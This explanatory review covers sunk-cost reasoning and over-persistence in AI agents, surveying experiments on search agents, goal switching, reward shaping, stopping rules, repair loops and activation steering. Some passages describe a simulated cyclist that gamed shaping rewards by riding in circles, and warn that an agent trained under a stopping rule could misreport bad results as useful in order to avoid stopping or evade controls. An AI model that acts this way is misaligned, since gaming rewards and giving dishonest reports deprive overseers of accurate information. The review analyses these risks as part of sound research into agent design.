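As with the phone calls, a cleaner test would vary only the price of the earlier searches, keeping their results and the remaining money the same. Imitation and bad forecasting don't depend on the price, so if agents switched less often after more expensive searches, the expense itself would be the likely reason.

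Xiao and Yu also found that an agent can stick to a wrong approach before it has put any work into it. In another set of questions, the user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. This reduced accuracy by 43.5 points in GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 points in GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna included the suggested name in 79% of its searches, up from 14% without the suggestion, and as a result it often failed to find the documents that contradicted the suggestion.

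The user's mistaken suggestion had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5, although the dead-end history had affected it more than it had affected either GPT model. A single trait of stubbornness therefore doesn't explain the results, since an agent that resists a user's mistake may still continue a failed approach recorded in its own history.

### Persisting too long and switching too soon

The search experiment can detect only agents that persist too long. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used a game that can also detect agents that give up too early. Psychologists had designed the game to study when people abandon a goal. The player earns a point for each fishing net filled with a single kind of animal. On each turn the game offers different numbers of crabs, octopuses and fish. The player can add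 more of the animal already in the net or switch to another kind, but switching empties the net.

Suppose a net needs 40 animals and already contains 12 crabs. If each turn now offers either 4 crabs or 14 octopuses, finishing with crabs would take seven more turns and starting again with octopuses would take three, so the player should switch. If the net already contained 36 crabs, one more turn would fill it, so the player should stay.

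To allow for this kind of progress, Molinaro and colleagues calculated how much a player would gain by abandoning its goal at each point in the game. They then estimated the gain at which the player was equally likely to stay or switch. This gain is 0 for a perfect player, positive for one that persists too long and negative for one that switches too soon. Each model played 40 times.

| Player | Gain at which it was equally likely to stay or switch | Average nets filled |
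|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing because it switched too rarely to measure. It never abandoned its first choice of animal in 30 of its 40 games, and it switched once in each of the other ten. GPT-5 also persisted longer than people. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B were about as persistent as people, though Qwen3 32B filled fewer nets, partly because it was worse at choosing a new animal when it switched. The human data were publicly available, so Gemini 2.5 Pro might have matched people because it had seen the data in training.

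A player that tended to repeat its last choice would also get a positive score, even if it ignored how full the net was, so these scores don't show that the models were reluctant to lose what they had put in the net. Separating reluctance from repetition would require checking whether the tendency to stay grew as the net filled, after allowing for the value of that progress.

The main experiment in the same study suggests that some models simply repeat their choices. Players chose one of six potions to brew, then tried to find the right ingredients and their order. They had 144 free attempts, and no potion had more than 24 possible recipes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as in the previous turn 93% of the time, although only 7% of its attempts succeeded. People repeated their choice 54% of the time and succeeded in 40% of attempts.

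In at least half of its games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never found a correct recipe. Since it rarely changed potions, it must often have repeated recipes that had already failed. Failures can be a good reason to continue when each one rules out an option, as with the ring of keys, but repeating a failed recipe rules out nothing new. GPT-5.4, which played the original game through a web browser, also tended to repeat the same potions and ingredients whether or not they had worked.

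Such behaviour can depend on details unrelated to past spending. When Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the structure of the game, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 7% to 45%. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning effort in the potion game, so it may behave differently with more reasoning.

Centaur made the opposite mistake. Although this language model was trained on psychology experiments to predict human choices, it gave up on nets that people would have finished, and filled only about half as many. It resembles the constantly switching AI in Gwern's example. But Centaur often gave answers that weren't among the available options, and the experimenters had to ask it again, so its early switching may reflect erratic choices more than a consistent preference for new goals.

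Reasoning models can also drop a promising line of thought before working it out, which researchers have called "underthinking" since 2025. Like an agent with a short planning horizon, such a model needs a better estimate of what a few more steps along the same line would achieve.

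## Designing agents that stop when they should

An agent can persist too long because of what its designers reward, what it remembers, how it forecasts, or how it turns a forecast into an action. A designer who corrects the wrong one can make the agent worse.

### Rewards for effort and for finishing

An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may never get there by trial and error, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add small rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. But the agent may learn to collect the small rewards and neglect the task. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards its goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

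Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which it discounts each step of delay. The best policy is then the same as it would be without the bonus.

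The proof adds up the bonuses along a path. The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. After discounting, the second contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so the terms in $\Phi(s_1)$ cancel. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent's actions can't change. If the task ends, its final state must have a potential of zero. Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in some environment.

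Suppose an agent is working on a hopeless project and has only two states, "working" and "stopped". Each step of work gives a reward of −1 and achieves nothing. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, working forever is worth −10 and stopping is worth 0, so the agent should stop. If the designer adds a bonus of 2 for each step of work, working forever is worth +10 and the agent never stops.

For this bonus to fit the formula, $(0.9 - 1)\,\Phi(\text{working})$ would have to equal 2, which makes the potential of working −20. The formula also requires a reward of 20 for stopping. With that reward, stopping is worth 20 and working forever is worth 10, so the agent stops immediately. The original bonus did harm because the designer rewarded effort but left out the reward for stopping.

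A fixed bonus for finishing makes an agent persist, but it doesn't create the sunk-cost effect, because it is the same on day one as on day one hundred. A bonus that grows with past spending can create the effect, as the penalty for quitting does in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. A designer can safely give credit for effort only if the agent loses that credit when the project ends, whether it finishes or quits.

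The theorem is about the best policy, but designers add shaping to influence what an agent does before it finds that policy. If training ends before the agent finds it, the agent may keep habits that the bonus encouraged.

Some trainers avoid bonuses and give a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else. Quitting then gets the same reward as failing. If steps carry no penalty, even a 2% chance of success is better than none, so the agent has no reason to quit. But if the task is worth 100 to the user and the remaining attempts would cost 5 in computing, continuing has a forward-looking value of 2% of 100 minus 5, or −3. Like the robot that always finishes its shed, an agent trained this way could waste a lot of money without showing the sunk-cost effect.

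The trainer can penalise each step, or let an agent that quits use the time it saves on another task. The virtual foragers learned to leave at about the right time because leaving led to a fresh patch. Giving the agent a small reward for quitting is riskier. Early in training, the agent fails at almost everything, so quitting may be its best option, and it may then never practise enough to improve.

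### What the agent should remember

Deleting an agent's history would prevent past spending from influencing it, but would also delete the evidence that a project is failing. In the example of the friend whose phone number may be out of date, the first call is worth making, but a second call after that fails is not. An agent without a memory always believes it is about to make the first call, so it keeps calling. If it stops only after ten calls, it loses about 3.50 on average, while an agent that remembers its first failure gains 0.25.

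The agent should keep any information that helps predict the future, such as the work remaining, the failures so far and the budget left. It can usually discard what the failures cost, unless that helps predict later costs, as the cost of an expensive oil well may.

How an agent records its failures matters too. If a search tool sometimes breaks down and recovers, the length of the current run of failures is more informative than the total. An agent that has had ten useless results in total should keep using the tool if the latest result was good, while an agent that has had only five may have good reason to stop if its last five results were all useless.

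### Acting on evidence of failure

An agent may not use the right information even when it has it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave language-model agents questions that required two facts from a collection of ten paragraphs. Each agent had eight actions to search, look up a keyword or answer. In some trials, the experimenters replaced every search result with a paragraph from an unrelated question. In others, the source failed only for the first one, two or three results, or only from the third result on, so neither always abandoning the source nor always staying with it was right.

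After each result, the experimenters asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, so that the question couldn't influence the original. The agents called 97–100% of a failing source's results useless. Yet after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered at that point on only one of 284 questions. When the experimenters made it answer then, it got 114 of the 284 right.

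Overestimating the source doesn't fully explain this. Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates of success favoured answering at 595 decision points, but it answered at only 32.

The experimenters then used the harness, the program that runs the agent's tools, to enforce a rule that after five useless results in a row, the agent could only answer. The table shows the percentage of questions that four openly available models got right, averaged over the kinds of source. "Told the budget" means the prompt gave the number of actions and warned that an unanswered question counted as wrong.

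| Model | No help | Told the rule | Told the budget | Rule enforced | Told the budget, rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 | 20.6 | 32.8 | 23.7 | 37.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3 | 26.7 | 31.2 | 32.8 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 43.9 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 | 52.6 | 58.1 | 57.2 | 57.8 |

Telling the agents the rule did little, but enforcing it helped all four. Enforcing it also raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 50.1% to 59.8%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 63.2% to 65.3%, but this could be chance because its test had only 100 questions.

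Telling the agents their budget was often about as effective as the rule. But the three smaller models then mostly waited until the last action to answer. When the experimenters doubled the budget, these models answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, made about twice as many calls to a failing source, and were no more accurate. With the enforced rule, the agents answered at the same point under either budget.

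To find out whether evidence affects stopping, Zhang and colleagues compared agents at the same step. Some had received only useless results, while others had received a useful result earlier but a useless one most recently. An agent that responds to a run of failures should stop and answer more often when all its results have been useless. But without help, all four open models answered slightly less often in that case, perhaps because the other agents had something useful to answer with. Even when shown a running count of useless results, the three smaller models didn't stop in response to it.

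The experiment didn't vary the price of the earlier searches, so it isn't evidence of the sunk-cost effect. It shows that an agent can recognise failure and still not act on it, a problem that removing a concern for past spending wouldn't fix.

The experimenters chose five for the rule because it worked best on their practice questions, and no source in the main experiment took more than three results to recover. When they tested sources that recovered after four or five, the rule sometimes made the agent give up just too soon. Some of the rule's benefit came from simply making the agent answer. A version that labelled results useless at random, but equally often, did only 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points worse.

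They also tested Search-R1, a model that other researchers had trained to search by rewarding correct final answers. When the source failed, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until its budget ran out on 45%. It was no more likely to stop after a longer run of failures. These results fit the worry about training only on outcomes, but they didn't test the same model without that training, so we can't tell whether the training was responsible.

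Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode helped it stop querying a failing source, but also made it give up too early. It answered from memory on 97% of the questions with a failing source, up from 11% with reasoning off. When the source recovered after two failures, it answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions.

### When to stop repairing

An agent that writes code or solves maths problems often checks its answer, repairs it and checks again, so its designer has to decide how many repairs to allow. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026), a study of such loops in software tools, finds that developers often choose the limit arbitrarily and rarely justify it with evidence.

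Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, derive a limit from the chance that a repair does harm. Let $b$ be the probability that the current answer is correct. A repair fixes a wrong answer with probability $\alpha$ and breaks a correct one with probability $\beta$. One more repair then changes the chance of being correct by

$$(1-b)\,\alpha - b\,\beta,$$

which is positive only if $b$ is below $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If $\alpha$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the limit is 75%. An agent that is 60% sure of its answer gains 6 points from another repair, while one that is 90% sure loses 6. The number of earlier repairs matters only if it changes $b$.

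To estimate $b$, the agent asks a language model eight times whether the answer is valid and combines the votes using Bayes' rule. The designer must first estimate how often the model makes mistakes in this check, and also needs examples of repairs with known results to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Wu and colleagues used up to 300 such examples.

The table shows the percentage of valid final answers to school maths problems. For the last two rows, the experimenters deliberately gave an unsuitable prompt to the model that makes the repairs.

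| Model and setting | No repair | Five repairs | Stopping rule | Cautious fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, good repairs | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, bad repairs | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, bad repairs | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |

When repairs were bad, the stopping rule beat making five repairs by 60.6 points on Qwen2.5-3B. It beat making no repairs by only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, so most of the benefit came from leaving the answers alone. When repairs were good, the rule stopped slightly too soon.

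It failed badly with Llama-3-8B because the checker accepted valid and invalid answers at almost the same rate, which made the estimate of $b$ worthless. Wu and colleagues propose a fallback for such cases that keeps the old answer unless the new one wins at least five more of the eight votes. The fallback gives up some of the gains from good repairs, but it prevented the collapse. A designer should therefore check that a signal distinguishes success from failure before using it to decide when to stop.

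### Handing the decision to another model

Since agents often fail to act on their own evidence, a designer might let a separate controller decide when to stop. Vats (2026) tested this in *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on Linux terminal tasks. The controllers were a set of fixed rules, a small language model, and Jev, a cheap model designed to choose between fixed options. The program running the agent consulted the controller every ten steps, after repeated failures, commands or output, and when the agent asked to finish. The controller could tell the agent to investigate, change approach or check its work, or it could abandon the task.

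Across 21 tasks with three attempts each, the agent passed 73.0% of the time both with the Jev controller and with no controller. Jev raised the cost per attempt by 19%, with a plausible range of 2% to 36%. Vats also included a placebo that gave random advice at the same moments, matching the frequencies of Jev's earlier choices. The placebo cost about the same as no controller, and Jev cost 22% more than the placebo. The study was too small to detect modest differences in pass rate, and 14 of the 21 tasks were easy.

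Jev's estimates of the probability that a task was complete separated successes from failures better than the other controllers' estimates did. But those estimates averaged 50% for finished runs, 87% of which had succeeded, so Jev made the agent check work that was usually correct.

No controller abandoned a task, though abandoning was the only action meant to save money. On one task, all 15 runs continued until they reached a time or spending limit. Vats suggests correcting the agent's success probabilities and giving the controller stopping actions that it will use.

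Using a fresh reviewer might seem to be another way to avoid the sunk-cost effect, because the reviewer didn't do the earlier work. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes a commenter who recommends periodically pretending that you have been teleported into your current situation. Dunegan's study in a working organisation found conditional support for giving later decisions to a person who hadn't made the first one.

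Handing a decision to a new manager may help people because the new manager has no earlier choice to justify. That gives little reason to expect the same benefit in language models, since describing the dead-end work as someone else's made no clear difference to how often they switched. Removing the record of the dead-end searches could still help, because models given that record switched less often than models given an unrelated one.

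But the reviewer needs to know what failed, or it may repeat the same mistakes. It also needs to know why the work began. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* warns that strict policing of projects can go wrong when later managers don't understand the original reasons. A sensible compromise would be to give the reviewer the goal, the reasons for the current approach, and a short list of what the agent has tried and learned. The controllers in Vats's study received similar information, including counts of failures, and still never abandoned a task. A fresh reviewer therefore also needs a rule for acting on what it is given.

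### Changing the model from inside

A designer can try to alter the calculations inside a model instead of adding rules around it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with activation steering in *CogBias*. They gave a model pairs of prompts, one encouraging it to trust a mental shortcut and one warning against it. They then averaged the difference in the model's internal activity to get a direction they could subtract while it answered other questions.

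One of the four groups of biases covers judgement and decisions, including sunk costs, anchoring and preference for the status quo. Steering reduced the measured bias in this group by an average of 27.9% across versions of Llama and Qwen. This result is pooled, so we can't tell from it how much steering reduced the sunk-cost effect.

It is also doubtful whether the chosen direction mattered. Steering along it lowered Llama's bias score by 0.121 on a scale from 0 to 1, while steering along a random direction lowered it by 0.111. For Qwen, the figures were 0.120 and 0.123. Neither difference is statistically significant. Disturbing a model may reduce the measured bias simply by making its answers less systematic.

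The side effects make this explanation more plausible. Steering against judgement biases lowered Qwen's average score on 25 other tests by 19 percentage points. Llama lost less than one point, but only with much weaker steering than the main result used, and weak steering reduced its bias by just 5–9%. In an early check with ten questions, such as what the capital of France is, accuracy fell to zero at strengths of 1 and above, while the setting that worked best against Llama's judgement biases had a strength of 2.6.

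Warnings in the prompt didn't work well either. When Huang and colleagues told models to think carefully and consider only objective facts, accuracy on the judgement questions fell by 4.4 points on average. The same kind of instruction greatly reduced the models' tendency to choose the first answer on a list, so we can't assume that a remedy for one bias will work for another.

### Remedies that people use

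People often set a budget for a project. This caps the loss if their forecasts are wrong, but it can also lead them to abandon a profitable project, as in Heath's experiments. Suppose a project has used up its budget of 100, and spending another 5 would certainly finish it and earn 50. Stopping because the budget has run out forgoes a net gain of 45. Unless there is no more money to spend, reaching the budget should trigger a new forecast instead of an automatic stop.

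In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways of making people more responsive to bad news about a project. One of the most effective was to make negative outcomes less threatening. This has no obvious equivalent for an agent that isn't protecting its reputation, though telling a model in its prompt that its job is at risk might create a similar problem. Dunegan's study in a working organisation didn't support the related advice to reduce the risk of failure.

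Simonson and Staw also found that it helped to set minimum targets in advance and change course if the project missed them. Designers can easily give a machine such targets, as in the rule about five useless results, but they still have to choose them well. For the ring of four keys, a rule to stop after two failures would abandon the search just when the next attempt had become more likely to succeed.

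Holding people accountable for how they decide, rather than for the result, also seemed to help. A trainer could imitate this by rewarding an agent for stopping when the evidence justified it, even if continuing would have succeeded by luck. But the human evidence is weak. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the accountability findings, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, which failed.

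Agents may try to avoid triggering such controls, as some loan officers did at the bank mentioned earlier. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, found that closer monitoring and changing the person in charge of a loan both reduced escalation. However, some officers avoided lowering a borrower's credit rating when that would prompt the bank to intervene, and they increased their commitment to those borrowers.

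The rule in Zhang and colleagues' experiment has the same weakness, because it relies on the agent's own judgement that a result is useless. They applied it to models that had already finished training. If a designer trained an agent under such a rule, and stopping meant failing the task, the agent could keep running and sometimes earn a reward by calling a bad result useful. Training could therefore unintentionally make its judgements less honest. A separate detector would be harder to influence. In the same experiment, a simple program that checked whether a result shared enough words with the question worked about as well as the agent's own judgement.

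### A test for the sunk-cost error

Before choosing a remedy, a designer needs to know whether the agent shows the sunk-cost effect. The test for it should vary only the amount spent on the earlier work, as in the tests suggested for the phone calls and the search agents.

Suppose an agent has made several failed attempts at a task and can make one more. This attempt costs 30 and pays 100 if it succeeds. The experimenter tells the agent the chance of success and varies it between trials. An agent that maximises expected money should try whenever the chance is above 30%.

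After the failed attempts, the agent sees a random draw that sets their total price at either 50 or 200. The experimenter then adjusts the agent's account so that the same amount is left either way. A random price gives the agent no information about the task, and since the price is set after the attempts, the agent can't have been keener on the tasks that turned out to be expensive.

The table shows what five agents would do and how much each loses on average compared with the unbiased one, assuming every chance of success from 0 to 100% is equally common.

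| Agent | Tries if chance exceeds (spent 50) | Tries if chance exceeds (spent 200) | Average loss (spent 50) | Average loss (spent 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Acts as if quitting cost a tenth of past spending | 25% | 10% | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Underestimates every chance by 10 points | 40% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Never quits | 0% | 0% | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Always quits | 100% | 100% | 24.50 | 24.50 |

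Only the second agent shows the sunk-cost effect, because only its limit changes with past spending. But the agent that never quits and the one that always quits lose much more money. A test that measured only the effect of past spending would give both a perfect score. The test should therefore record attempts that weren't worth making, worthwhile attempts that the agent turned down, and the money lost through each.

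The experimenter should also raise the price of the next attempt in some trials. If the agent ignores that price too, it may not be treating the numbers as costs, and its indifference to past prices would be weak evidence that it is free of sunk-cost reasoning. With language models, it would help to describe the task in ordinary terms, so that the model doesn't recognise a textbook experiment, and to let the model make the failed attempts itself.

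Most of the trials should have chances of success near the point where the agent switches between making the attempt and stopping. Detecting a difference of five percentage points there takes about 1,600 trials at each price. The designer can then repeat the test with a proposed remedy. If a stopping rule saves 2 per trial by preventing attempts that weren't worth making but loses 3 per trial by preventing worthwhile ones, the agent is better off without the rule.
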